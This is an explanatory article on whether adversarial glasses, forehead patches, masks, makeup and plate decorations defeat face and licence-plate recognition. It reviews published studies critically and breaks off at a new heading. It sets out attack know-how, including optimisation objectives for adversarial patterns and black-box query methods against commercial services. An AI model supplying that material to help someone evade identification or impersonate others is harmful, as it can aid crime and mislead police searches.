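# Do Adversarial Accessories and Patterns Defeat Face and Licence-Plate Recognition?

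## How face and licence-plate recognition work, and what defeating them means

Face recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces and reports a match when two are similar enough. An automatic licence-plate reader (ALPR) is a camera with software that finds number plates in images, reads their characters and stores the result. Police forces use both to look for wanted people and vehicles, and plate readers also serve toll roads, car parks and border posts. Researchers, artists and small companies have published designs or sold products that they say stop these systems from working, such as patterned glasses, makeup, clothing, number-plate frames and wraps for whole cars.

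A video or paper in which an adversarial accessory or pattern fools some piece of software rarely shows whether it will also fool a camera on the street. A recognition system is a chain of separate programs, often with a person at the end, and "fooled" may refer to any link in that chain.

### From a video frame to an alert

Face recognition works by discarding nearly all of its input. In an example from *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), the system reduces a surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values to five points on a face, then to a crop of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, and finally to a single score.

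Before identification begins, a program called a detector finds the person, face, vehicle or plate in an image. A face detector returns a box around each face and a confidence score for each box. Du, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition*, list small faces, odd angles, bad light and covered features as things that make face detection harder. When the detector returns no box, the later stages have nothing to work on in that frame.

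Next, the software aligns the face. It locates a few landmarks, often five, and uses them to rotate and scale the face into a standard upright crop (112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in total). This also rotates and scales anything the person wears on the face.

A neural network then converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers the system uses to compare faces. Its developers train it to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. British police call the embedding a template. According to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for forces in England and Wales, each algorithm has its own kind of template, so a force that changes its algorithm has to generate new templates from the original photographs.

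To compare two embeddings, many systems use cosine similarity:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here *x* is the embedding of the face in front of the camera and *y* is the embedding of a stored face. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and drops towards 0 as they become unrelated. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) distinguishes this from ordinary image classification, which picks one label from a fixed list. The distinction matters when reading experiments, because making a classifier switch from one name to another on a short list is a different task from pushing a similarity score below a set value.

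That set value is the threshold, the score above which the operator's system accepts a detection or a match. *City Sentinel* (2026) describes a surveillance system built from widely used components, with a threshold of 0.35 chosen after some experimenting. Computer Weekly reported tests in which 0.6 was the suitable setting for NEC's NeoFace V4, on a scale from zero to one, while some police deployments of a rival product, Corsight's Apollo 4, have run at 55. Interpreting a score such as 0.45 therefore requires knowing the product and its threshold.

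In live use, the system compares each passing face with a watchlist, the set of stored faces or plates it searches. BBC News' *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says* describes a demonstration in Walthamstow, where a correspondent walked past the Metropolitan Police's cameras after officers had added her photograph to the system. The day's watchlist held 16,000 names. Her face scored 0.7 and the officers' handsets bleeped. The police explained that they treat any score under 0.64 as unreliable and delete the image.

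Police also run searches after the event, for example by comparing a still from a shop camera with a large archive. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, explains that such a search has two settings: how many of the top candidates to return, and how similar a candidate must be to make the list. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the American standards institute NIST, separates "identification", where the similarity threshold is above zero, from "investigation", where the threshold is zero and a person looks through the top candidates.

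After an alert, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether they show the same person, according to the UK government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition*. Even a match that the officer accepts may lead to little action. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes an alert in Victoria after which officers questioned a man briefly and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

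### A threshold in numbers

Suppose plain photographs of a woman score 0.62 for similarity to her picture on a watchlist, and the operator has set the match threshold at 0.40. When she puts on patterned glasses, the score falls to 0.45. The maker of the glasses could truthfully advertise a 27% reduction in similarity, but the system would still report a match because 0.45 is above 0.40.

If a second operator runs the same software with the threshold at 0.50, the same woman wearing the same glasses triggers no alert, even though the glasses have not improved.

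Video makes it harder for her to avoid recognition, because a camera films a pedestrian for several seconds and her scores rise and fall as she turns her head and walks through patches of shade. If four frames give 0.33, 0.38, 0.45 and 0.36, three fall below the first operator's threshold, but the 0.45 is enough to trigger an alert. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) likewise uses the highest score from each appearance of a person. A demonstration that shows only one low-scoring frame therefore doesn't show whether another frame would have triggered an alert.

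An investigative search may have no threshold and simply rank candidates by score. Her score of 0.45 would still put her first if the next-best candidate scored 0.30.

In the same evaluation, the laboratory tested different thresholds by comparing video of 401 people with about 180,000 stored faces. The people had made nearly 4,000 passes in front of working police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. With the threshold at 45, the software recognised people on 93.8% of their passes and produced 48 false alerts. At 55, it recognised them on 89.3% and produced seven false alerts. At 63, it recognised them on 83.1% and produced none. Operators choose a threshold according to whether missed matches or false alerts concern them more.

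These people were not testing any evasion device, though several wore sunhats and sunglasses because the weather was bright. At a threshold of 55, the software missed them about one time in ten, and the recognition rate ranged from 84% one day in Oxford Street to 93% another day at Piccadilly Circus. So if someone walks past a camera once in special glasses and sets off no alert, the software might have missed them without the glasses too. The later section on testing covers how many passes it takes to tell the difference.

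Police can also change the threshold without telling the public. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that British police chiefs ordered a higher threshold for searches of the national custody-photo database after a review in 2024 found bias in the results. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. A disguise that failed at the lower threshold could well have worked at the higher one. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to say which threshold is now in use, so outsiders can't tell how far a disguise would have to lower the match score.

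### What a plate reader records

Classic plate readers work in a similar series of steps. *Layout-Independent License Plate Recognition via Integrated Vision and Language Models* (2025) describes three modules, which find the plate, separate its characters, and read each one. Newer systems often skip the separation and read the whole plate at once. Both kinds must find the plate first, and *PatrolVision* (2025) calls plate detection the foundation of the process because an error there carries through to reading the characters.

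Licence-plate recognition outputs a short string of letters and digits, which the system can look up in a list of wanted vehicles. One wrong character is enough to make an exact lookup fail, whereas face recognition does not depend on any single feature in this way.

Plate readers may also log much more than the plate. Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras many police departments use, advertises its Falcon model as recording a vehicle's body type, make and colour, along with decals, bumper stickers and accessories. The company calls this combination a "Vehicle Fingerprint" and says its software also identifies partial, missing and covered plates. Police can search the record for up to 30 days. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, quotes a 2024 company presentation that promotes the feature for cases "when you don't have full plate information".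 These claims come from sales material that gives no error rates, so how well such searches work is an open question.

Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* gives "green sedan with American flag bumper sticker" as an example of a search an officer might type in. Decorating a car to hide it may therefore give police another search term. The decoration would also have to spoil several pictures, since a Falcon camera takes roughly six to twelve stills of each passing vehicle, according to ZDNET, as quoted by the blog beSpacific.

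The two technologies retain data differently, at least in these examples. The British police systems delete the biometric data of passers-by who match nobody on the watchlist. The Flock camera keeps a record of every car, wanted or not, which an officer may have reason to search for a week later.

### Adversarial examples and patches

Hats and scarves hide parts of a face, but many of the products in the following sections are meant to create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer. A neural network computes its output by arithmetic on pixel values, so a person who has the model can calculate which small changes to the pixels would raise or lower a given score. Enough of these changes can produce a large error, and in an image file the altered picture may look the same as the original to a person.

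Nobody can adjust every pixel of a street camera's picture. An adversarial patch gets round this: it is a printed pattern, confined to one area, that its maker computes to mislead a model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the altered image as

$$x^{adv} = (1 - M)\cdot x + M \cdot p$$

where *x* is the original picture, *p* the pattern, and *M* a mask that equals 1 where the pattern sits and 0 everywhere else. The rest of the face stays as it was. Within its own area the pattern does not have to be subtle, which is why so many of these objects are garish.

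The maker may want to cause either of two errors. Evasion, which many papers call dodging, means not being recognised, so the wearer's score against her own stored photograph has to fall below the threshold. Impersonation means being recognised as a chosen other person or plate. For a face, the score against that person's photograph has to rise above the threshold. Privacy from a street camera requires evasion, while unlocking a stranger's phone requires impersonation. Results for one do not necessarily apply to the other.

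How much the maker knows about the target model matters a great deal. In a white-box test, the maker can inspect the model's internals and use them to compute the pattern. In a black-box test, the maker can at most submit pictures and observe the output, and often computes the pattern against a substitute model in the hope that it will also work on the real one. Success against a model other than the one used to compute the pattern is called transfer. Wang and colleagues consider white-box access often impractical in real conditions, and they list transfer to commercial and confidential systems among the field's unsolved problems.

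Someone who buys adversarial glasses is in a weaker position than most black-box researchers. She cannot submit test images to a police system, cannot see the scores, and in the British case cannot find out the threshold. If the police replace their algorithm, the pattern has to transfer again, to a model with different embeddings.

Testing conditions make as much difference as access. In a digital test, researchers paste the pattern into image files and run the model on them. In a physical test, they put a printed object in front of a camera. The pattern degrades when it is printed and again when the camera captures it. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and paper and silk hold ink differently. The camera then resamples the printed pattern, with results that vary with distance, angle, light and weather. Wang and colleagues give this double conversion, from file to print and back, as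 the main reason attacks that do well in image files often fail in physical tests.

A physical test can still differ greatly from a deployed system, meaning a recognition product in actual use with its own cameras, software version, thresholds and human reviewers. In the usual laboratory test, a volunteer wears the printed object, a decent camera takes the picture under controlled conditions, and the researchers feed the image to an open-source model or a commercial online service. This tests the object, the camera and the model, but not the operator's settings or the effect of a crowd. Other experiments use complete systems, and the survey's examples are phone unlocking and apps such as Alipay. A phone compares one face, held close to the lens, with its owner's, whereas a street system has to find a face in a crowd and search for it among thousands, so an evasion device can succeed or fail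 in different ways.

Demonstrations with street cameras can also be misleading. The College of Policing defines a "zone of recognition" as the space in which a face is sharp and large enough for the software to use, and notes that it is generally smaller than the camera's field of view. A person filmed outside that zone may go unrecognised with or without an adversarial hat.

### Five outcomes that people call a defeat

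When someone says that a product "beats" a camera, any of the following may have happened.

| Outcome | What happened | What the operator may still have |
|---|---|---|
| No detection | The detector returned no box for the face or the plate | The footage, other frames, and for a car its make and colour |
| No match | The detector found the face, but no stored face scored above the threshold | A usable picture of the face, unless the operator deletes it |
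| Wrong match | Somebody else's stored face scored above the threshold | An alert with two photographs for an officer to compare |
| Misread plate | The software found the plate and got one or more characters wrong | A picture of the car, with the time and place |
| No stored image | The system kept no record of the passage | Nothing from this camera |

Researchers often publish their results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the pattern caused the intended error. A 90% rate for suppressing a detector's box and a 90% rate for pushing a similarity score below a threshold describe attacks on different programs, but a headline can easily describe either as "invisible to face recognition".

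Success at one stage also does not carry over to the next. In *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), who work for NEC, the maker of the NeoFace software, note that earlier research had attacked either the face detector or the matching stage, but not both. They explain that a large pattern on the face may stop the detector from finding it, in which case an attempt at impersonation fails because the altered face is never compared. They also mention systems with a "no face alarm", which goes off when no face is visible. At a guarded door with such an alarm, a pattern that defeats the detector attracts attention. Singh and colleagues built patterns that misled both stages, but they tested them in image files and had white-box access to both models.

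For simple evasion, making one stage fail can be enough. If the detector finds no face in any frame, the system has no face to match. But the detector has to miss the face in every frame, and detectors are hard to fool. One common type proposes many overlapping candidate regions for each face, and *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) explains that an attack has to spoil all of them at once, because the face may still be detected if a few survive. Patterned clothing usually targets separate software that detects whole people, and a pattern that defeats a face detector may have no effect on that software.

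The stage at which recognition fails matters even more for vehicles than for faces. A frame that prevents the software from finding the plate leaves the car visible, and a system like Flock's can still index the car by colour and body type. If the software finds the plate but misreads it, an automatic check against the list of wanted vehicles may find no match, but a person who opens the stored picture may read the plate easily. The misread number may also belong to another driver, in which case the police look for the wrong car.

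A wrong face match has a similar weakness when used as a disguise. It raises an alert, which leads an officer to compare photographs of two different people. The wearer may well be standing a few metres away in conspicuous glasses.

If someone wearing an anti-recognition scarf passes a police camera without triggering an alert, the result is informative only if the police had already put the wearer's photograph on the watchlist, as they did for the BBC's correspondent. Most people who pass these cameras are on no watchlist, so the system should not raise an alert for them anyway. Police forces also enrol people for their own tests. The College of Policing describes a "Blue Watchlist" of officers and staff who walk through the zone of recognition so that the force can count how often the system identifies them. Scarf sellers do not normally have such an arrangement, and without it they cannot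 tell whether the scarf prevented a match or there was no match to find.

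## Printed glasses, stickers and masks against face recognition

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and two colleagues printed patterned fronts for a pair of spectacles, and three of the four wore them in front of a camera. They had first trained the recognition software on their own faces, so they knew there was a match to prevent. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) credits them with the first study of a physical adversarial attack on face recognition.

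### The eyeglass frames of 2016

The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, started from a published neural network that could identify 2,622 celebrities. It scored 98.95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of test photographs. The researchers had no access to those celebrities to test the glasses, so they kept most of the network's layers and trained two new versions that included people who could wear them. One version was trained to identify five people from the laboratory and five film actors. The other was trained to identify 143 people, made up of 140 celebrities and three of the researchers. Training used about 40 photographs per person, and both versions correctly identified the person in about 97% of photographs held back from training.

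These networks are classifiers. Each one divides a total probability of 1 among the names on its list and outputs the name with the largest share. The percentages below therefore don't apply directly to a police system that compares embeddings.

The team had full white-box access. They began with frames of one plain colour, pasted them onto photographs of the wearer, and let a computer adjust the colours in small steps, each in the direction that most helped the attack. To impersonate a target, the computer looked for a pattern *r* that minimised

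$$\sum_{x \in X} \text{loss}(x + r,\; c_t) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

Here *X* is a set of photographs of the wearer, and the loss is small when the network gives the target's name, *c_t*. Summing the loss over many photographs favours a pattern that still works when the wearer's head or expression changes slightly. *TV*, total variation, grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because cameras capture such differences badly and the pattern should avoid them. *NPS*, the non-printability score, grows when the pattern contains colours that a printer can't produce. The two constants weight these penalties. For evasion, the computer instead maximised the loss for the wearer's own name.

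The printing terms matter because printing a pattern and scanning it back introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. When the team let the computer alter the whole face in an image file, it succeeded every time with changes that averaged 1.7 per pixel, which a person would probably not notice. Printing errors would obscure changes that small, so the printed attack needed a visible object with a bold pattern. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image.

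For the physical test, the wearers stood at a fixed distance from a digital camera in a room without exterior windows. They kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly while the team took 30 to 50 pictures per session. A picture counted as a successful evasion if the network's top match was anyone other than the wearer, and as a successful impersonation if the top match was the target, whom the team had chosen at random.

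| Wearer | People the network knew | Evasion | Impersonation target | Impersonation | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man, 41 | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| South Asian woman, 24 | 10 | 97% | Male colleague | 88% | 75% |
| Middle Eastern man, 24 | 10 | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| White man, 41 | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| South Asian woman, 24 | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
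| Middle Eastern man, 24 | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column applies a minimum probability of 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger one. The team chose these values so that the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine faces while almost never accepting a stranger who wasn't trying to deceive them. With these thresholds, two of the six impersonations no longer succeed, and the success rate of another falls by nearly half. A threshold would have made little difference to the evasion results, because in five of the six cases the wearer's own name received an average probability of 0.03 or less.

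With the standard frames, the third wearer fooled the ten-person network in none of his pictures. The researchers suspected that this was because he was the only person in its training photographs who wore glasses, so the network identified any face with glasses as his. They then gave him larger frames, which covered 10% of the image, and he fooled the network in 80% of his pictures. Researchers normally change an object until it works, but a customer who buys one pair of glasses cannot do this.

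Sharif and colleagues thought their test conditions were realistic for a camera inside a building that controls access. They wrote that street surveillance would be harder to fool, since the wearer controls neither the light nor the distance there.

### What they did to Face++

The same work includes a test of Face++, a commercial online recognition service. The researchers uploaded the photographs they had used for the ten-person network, and Face++ trained a ten-person recogniser on them. They then submitted images with glasses digitally drawn onto the faces, rather than photographs of people wearing printed glasses.

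Face++ returned the three most likely names for each file, with a confidence score for each name. The team's program used those scores to gradually steer a group of candidate patterns towards the target. If the target's name was not among the three, the program first steered towards a person whose name was, then towards the target. Sharif and colleagues tried four pairs of source and target, three times each. Every attempt succeeded, and the average for each pair ranged from 25 to 134 queries. An attempt counted as a success if the target came first out of ten names. They applied no minimum confidence score and called the attempts preliminary.

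The researchers gave evasion a single sentence, reporting that randomly coloured glasses "worked immediately for several images", and moved on to impersonation. This is a problem for anyone who wants privacy from a camera, because if random colours are enough to make a ten-person recogniser fail, an evasion rate for computed frames means little without the rate for random frames to compare it with.

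The team also attacked what was then the most widely used face detector, again only in image files. By altering pixels on the face, they made 19 of 20 faces undetectable. When they drew accessories such as a blond wig or a winter hat onto the faces before altering the pixels, they made all 20 undetectable with much smaller pixel changes. They left physical tests of this attack for later.

### The second set of glasses

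In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) used thousands of pictures of real spectacles to train a neural network to draw new frames. A second network learned to distinguish the drawn frames from real ones, and the output of the recognition network under attack showed how badly each drawing misled it. The first network learned from both signals, so its frames came to look more like glasses sold in shops.

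Before training the generator to deceive anything, the researchers had it draw ordinary frames and pasted these onto test photographs. A network trained to recognize 143 people gave the wrong name 27% of the time. The researchers thought this happened because some people's training photographs had never included glasses. After they retrained the network with frames added to the training faces, the error rate fell to 5%. Even after retraining, OpenFace, a much smaller open-source network, misidentified faces with ordinary frames 14% of the time in its ten-person version and 22% in its 143-person version. The 2016 experiments had not included such retraining, so some of the successes reported then may have been due more to glasses in general than to the pattern on them.

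The same three authors then tested the new glasses and the 2016 method on camera against the networks hardened in this way. They moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle, and the team took about 75 video frames per attempt. On average, the new glasses evaded recognition in 97% of frames and the 2016 method in 67%, but the older method's results varied widely between wearers. For two of them, it still worked in at least 82% of frames against every network. For Sharif, who had needed the larger eyeglass frames in 2016, it failed in every video frame against three of the four networks and worked in 36% against the fourth.

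Impersonation success rates averaged about 68% with the new glasses and 31% with the old method. The 68% figure leaves out some failures because the researchers drew another target when a randomly chosen one proved too difficult. In one case they went through four before an attempt worked. Evasion results don't have this problem because evasion doesn't require a target.

Sharif and colleagues also used a lamp to vary the lighting from about as dim as a corridor to as bright as a shop. The evasion rate stayed at 96%, but only because they had modelled how light affects the printed colours when computing the pattern. Without that step, one wearer's average fell from 88% to 40%. Turning or tilting the head ten degrees away from the camera roughly halved the odds of success against the larger type of network, but a ten-degree tilt up or down raised them against OpenFace.

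The researchers tested whether the glasses worked on software they were not made for by running the successful video frames through the other type of network. Frames that had evaded the larger type also evaded OpenFace 44% to 52% of the time, while those that had evaded OpenFace also evaded the larger type 20% to 28% of the time. Ordinary glasses already confused OpenFace fairly often, so part of the higher rate probably comes from wearing any glasses at all. Both networks had also learned the same people from much the same photographs, which made this an easier test than an unfamiliar system would be.

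An online survey tested whether the glasses were inconspicuous. The 301 participants saw flat pictures of frames, without faces, and judged whether the designs were real. They judged the real designs to be real 61% of the time, the new adversarial designs 47% of the time, and the 2016 designs about a third of the time.

### Cameras that work in the dark

Many access-control systems photograph faces in near-infrared light, which is invisible to the eye and lets a camera work in the dark. The pictures are in shades of grey and vary less with the surrounding light, so some researchers expected these systems to be harder to fool.

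Cohen and Sharif, in *Accessorize in the Dark*, tested that expectation in 2023 with the eyeglass shape from the earlier work. Their glasses carried a printed grey pattern. They did not block or emit infrared light, unlike the products in a later section. The recognition models were closer to a deployed design than the classifiers of 2016, because they computed an embedding of the infrared face and compared it with embeddings of ordinary photographs in a gallery. For evasion, the computer maximised

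$$-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, G_{\text{true}}\big) \;+\; \max_{c \neq \text{true}} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, G_c\big)$$

where *f* turns a picture into an embedding, *δ* is the pattern on the glasses and *G* holds the gallery's embeddings. The first term pushes the wearer away from her own photograph. The second pulls her towards whichever other person she already resembles most.

With white-box access, an average of 98% of physical evasion attempts and 78% of impersonation attempts succeeded across six models. One model had been trained on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles as a defence, which cut impersonation to 37% but left evasion at 97%. Cohen and Sharif also found that patterns often transferred from one near-infrared model to another.

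All the models in this test chose the most similar person in the gallery, with no threshold for how similar that person had to be. A real door needs a threshold, or it would open to any stranger, because one employee is always the closest match. With a threshold, some of the impersonations would probably have failed. Some of the evasions would have become wrong matches, because the glasses raise the score of another person in the gallery. A wrong match might let the wearer through a door under another name, and it could raise an alert on a police watchlist.

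### Stickers and masks for software their makers cannot inspect

Someone on the street has no copy of the operator's network, so much of the later work has tried to make one printed object that works on many people and on software its makers have not seen. ArcFace, an openly published model that turns faces into embeddings, became the usual target. In 2019 Stepan Komkov and Aleksandr Petiushko published AdvHat, a hat sticker designed to fool ArcFace. The same year Petiushko and other colleagues described a black-and-white forehead patch meant to attack another version of the model.

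*Adversarial Mask* (2021), by Alon Zolfi and colleagues, put the pattern on a fabric face mask and used a single design for all wearers. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), the mask lowered ArcFace's average similarity score by 0.554 on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, and cut re-identification on CCTV to about 3%. A drop of 0.554 would take the woman's score in the earlier worked example from 0.62 to about 0.07, below every threshold mentioned so far. The 3% rate should be compared with the rate for an ordinary medical mask, which also hides the nose and mouth and which a later section covers.

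Kaznacheev, Petiushko and colleagues then made their own forehead patch, GaP. They used ArcFace as a black box, meaning their program could only submit two pictures and read the similarity score. The program built a grey, symmetrical pattern by trying small additions and keeping those that lowered the score most, over roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries. The researchers then tested the patch on FaceNet and SphereFace, which they had not used to make it.

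Unusually for this field, the paper also reports results for two simpler forehead patches, a plain grey rectangle and a piece of skin copied from a different person's forehead. The table gives the share of Labeled Faces in the Wild pairs in which the score fell below the model's threshold, all in digital tests.

| On the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
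| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

On ArcFace, the computed pattern clearly causes the effect, since neither of the other objects defeated the system nearly as often. On FaceNet, a patch of somebody else's skin defeated the system in 68.2% of pairs, and the computed pattern raised that to 86.4%. The paper presents the 86.4% as strong evidence of transfer, but the computed pattern accounts for only about 18 percentage points of it.

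In the physical test, ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, moving their heads naturally within about 15 degrees. The researchers added ten reference photographs of each person to a public collection of faces and counted the video frames in which the software misidentified the wearer. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 67% of frames under indoor light and in 66% to 72% under light reported as outdoor daylight. FaceNet did so in 92% to 99%. The paper is inconsistent about the setting, since its results include outdoor recordings but its limitations section refers to controlled indoor conditions.

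The patch's success rates against FaceNet are higher in the physical test than in the digital one, although printing and filming normally weaken a pattern. The most likely explanation is that the two tests define success differently. The digital test required the score to fall below a threshold, while the video test, as described, only required some stranger in the collection to score higher than the wearer, which is more likely when the collection is large. Kaznacheev and colleagues published no video results for people with a bare forehead or a blank patch, so the FaceNet figures don't show how many errors the patch caused and how many the software would have made anyway.

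If ArcFace fails on two thirds of frames, it would still correctly identify someone in about 33 frames during a ten-second approach to a camera recording ten frames a second. A live system that acts on the best frame needs only one with a high enough score. The team did not report how many of the ten people would have escaped recognition for a whole walk.

They did not test the attack on a commercial product either, though they cite the query limits of services such as Microsoft's Azure Face and Amazon's Rekognition as a reason to use fewer queries. They leave open whether the attack would work on commercial systems, and add that a human observer would probably notice the patch.

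### The software in front of the recogniser

Studies of whether attacks transfer between systems usually change only the recognition network. The operator of a deployed system can also replace other components, such as the face detector, which runs first and marks the boundaries of the face.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (October 2025), Croft, Du and colleagues kept the recognition network fixed and changed only the steps before it. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities using three published methods, which make slight changes across the whole image to prevent a match. All three methods had white-box access to the recogniser, ArcFace. The researchers then varied the face detector, choosing from seven common ones, and the way the software shrinks the cropped face to its standard size.

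The choice of face detector greatly affected the attack's success, while the method of shrinking the image made almost no difference. When the attack and the recognition system used the same detector, about 100% of the altered photographs escaped a match. With different detectors, the success rate fell to as low as 22%. Some detectors crop the face tightly and others include more forehead, chin or background, so after alignment and resizing the alteration lands on different pixels from those the attack was designed for.

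A mismatch did not always defeat the attack. In one case, changing the detector raised the average similarity between a photograph and its altered copy from −0.58 to 0.56, but 96% of the altered photographs still counted as successes because they scored below the system's threshold for a match. The researchers set this threshold separately for each system, at the score where it would wrongly accept 5% of comparisons between different people. A street system that compares each passer-by with thousands of stored faces could not tolerate that many errors and would need a stricter threshold. That would make evasion easier, so in this respect the study may understate how well the attack would work.

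In the main experiment, the researchers located the face in the clean photograph and reused that box for the altered one. When they ran the detector on the altered photograph instead, the box shifted slightly, and that alone weakened the attack. For one method, the average similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30. This applies to anything a person wears, because a camera never has the clean picture and must find the face with the glasses or patch already in view.

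Croft and colleagues partly remedied the problem by computing each alteration against a random mixture of detectors and image sizes. This raised one method's success rate against a difficult detector from 66% to 90%. They altered only image files and tested no accessories. But a photo of someone wearing printed glasses goes through the same cropping step, after the printer and the lens have already degraded the pattern, and the buyer doesn't know which detector the operator runs.

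### A person in front of a commercial camera

In March 2026, a group in Moscow tested an adversarial pattern on a commercial face recognition camera whose workings they could not inspect (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, *From Pixels to Reality*, 2026). Each volunteer stood in front of the camera and held a smartphone near the mouth, with the pattern shown on its screen rather than printed. The camera was of a kind used for access control, but the paper does not name its maker or model.

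Five volunteers took part, three women and two men. With each method, the researchers computed five patterns for each volunteer and tested each pattern five times. They used openly available recognition networks as stand-ins for the camera's software when computing the patterns. A trial counted as a success if the camera identified the volunteer as someone else. The two versions of the new method succeeded in 56% and 48% of trials, compared with 24%, 24% and 28% for three earlier methods shown on the same phone.

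The last of those figures is for the pattern from *Adversarial Mask*, which had cut re-identification on CCTV to about 3% when people wore it as a mask. Shown on a phone screen to unfamiliar software, it failed in 72% of trials. The comparison isn't fair to the mask, which Zolfi and colleagues designed as fabric covering half the face, but it shows that a success rate is a poor guide once both the object and the system have changed.

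Even the best method left the volunteer recognised in 44% of trials. Someone who wanted to get through a door could lower the phone and try again if the system allowed it, but someone who wanted to stay anonymous would have been named nearly half the time, even with a lit screen held to their chin. The paper reports that a black or white screen, or a random pattern, still results in the person being "correctly detected", which suggests that the effect comes from more than covering the mouth. However, it gives no rates for those screens, so they can't be compared with the 56% of trials in which the best method prevented recognition.

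They also do not state the camera's threshold. This is understandable for an off-the-shelf device, which reports a name and may never show the user a score. But the omission means nobody can tell whether the same phone would work on the same camera at a different setting.

The study also includes results for Face++, ten years after the first attempt to fool that service. Leonenkova and colleagues used the company's online service, with no door or street camera attached, to measure the similarity between a clean picture of the volunteer and one with the pattern. The five methods reduced the average similarity to between 0.755 and 0.804. The study ranks the methods by these scores but applies no threshold, so the figures don't show how often any method succeeded. The average score for every method would count as a match at a threshold of 0.70 and as a miss at 0.85.

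On MobileFaceNet, an openly published network, the same five methods gave average scores between 0.15 and 0.30. The two systems may use different scales, so their scores may not be directly comparable. But if a maker quoted only the MobileFaceNet scores, a buyer could not tell what to expect from Face++.

### Eighteen wearers

These researchers found a real weakness. With access to a network's internals, or enough chances to query it, they computed designs for printed objects that made ArcFace, OpenFace and several near-infrared models misidentify people standing in front of a camera. The objects affected ArcFace far more than ordinary objects in the same place did. In Moscow, the attack also worked about half the time against one commercial camera.

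Only eighteen people in total wore the GaP patch, the smartphone patterns or the two sets of glasses that Sharif's group tested in visible light, counting only once each of the three authors who wore both sets of glasses. Results varied widely between wearers, as Sharif's own failures with the 2016 method show, so a rate averaged over three or ten people is weak evidence of how well the object would work for someone else.

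None of these experiments had a wearer walk past a police or shop system in service, with the operator's watchlist and threshold, once with the object and once without it.

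## Makeup and disguises, from CV Dazzle to walk-through trials

In 2010, six years before the printed eyeglass frames, Adam Harvey, an art student in New York, showed in his master's thesis that makeup and hair could stop a computer from finding a face. He called the project CV Dazzle, short for "computer vision dazzle", after the angular paintwork that obscured the size and heading of warships in the First World War. His models wore bold patches of contrasting makeup, and hair covered parts of their faces.

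### The detector Harvey aimed at

Harvey, in *CV Dazzle*, explains that he designed the looks against one face detector, the Viola-Jones algorithm, which came free with a popular software library called OpenCV. It does not identify anyone. It scans a grey version of the picture one small window at a time and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles:

$$f = \sum_{p \in A} I(p) - \sum_{p \in B} I(p)$$

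Here *I(p)* is the brightness of pixel *p*, and *A* and *B* are two rectangles inside the window. If *A* lies over the upper cheeks and *B* over the eyes, *f* is usually large, because eye sockets are darker than cheeks. The detector groups many such comparisons into 20 to 25 stages, and a window has to pass every stage to count as a face.

To learn which features triggered the detector, Harvey had a program search for the images that scored as most face-like. They had dark areas around the eyes and under the nose, a stable nose bridge, and matching left and right halves. Dark makeup on a cheek or hair across the nose bridge can reverse some of the brightness differences, and an asymmetrical look makes the two halves differ. If the window then fails a single stage, the detector returns no box.

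Harvey tested photographs of five looks against four versions of the detector. Looks 2 to 5 prevented detection by all four, and Look 1 by all but the version for faces in profile. He cautions that these were still pictures with the pose and lighting of a passport photograph, and that overhead light would move the shadows and change the result.

The CV Dazzle looks worked widely because so many systems shared the same detector files. Harvey writes in *HyperFace*, his page on a later project, that breaking one of these files meant breaking it everywhere, and that this is no longer true of neural networks. Developers train their own neural detectors, which learn what faces look like from many photographs. These detectors have no fixed list of light and dark rectangles for makeup to reverse, and they can still use the mouth, jaw and outline of the head when a cheek is painted.

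DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines* presented some of the early looks and described them as validated against Facebook's software as well as OpenCV. By 2016, however, *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* reported that Facebook found the faces in the paper's CV Dazzle example images and asked the user to name the people in them. Facebook's detector still missed some dazzled faces, but a few good detections are enough to start building a model of someone's face.

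### Nine more years of makeup tips

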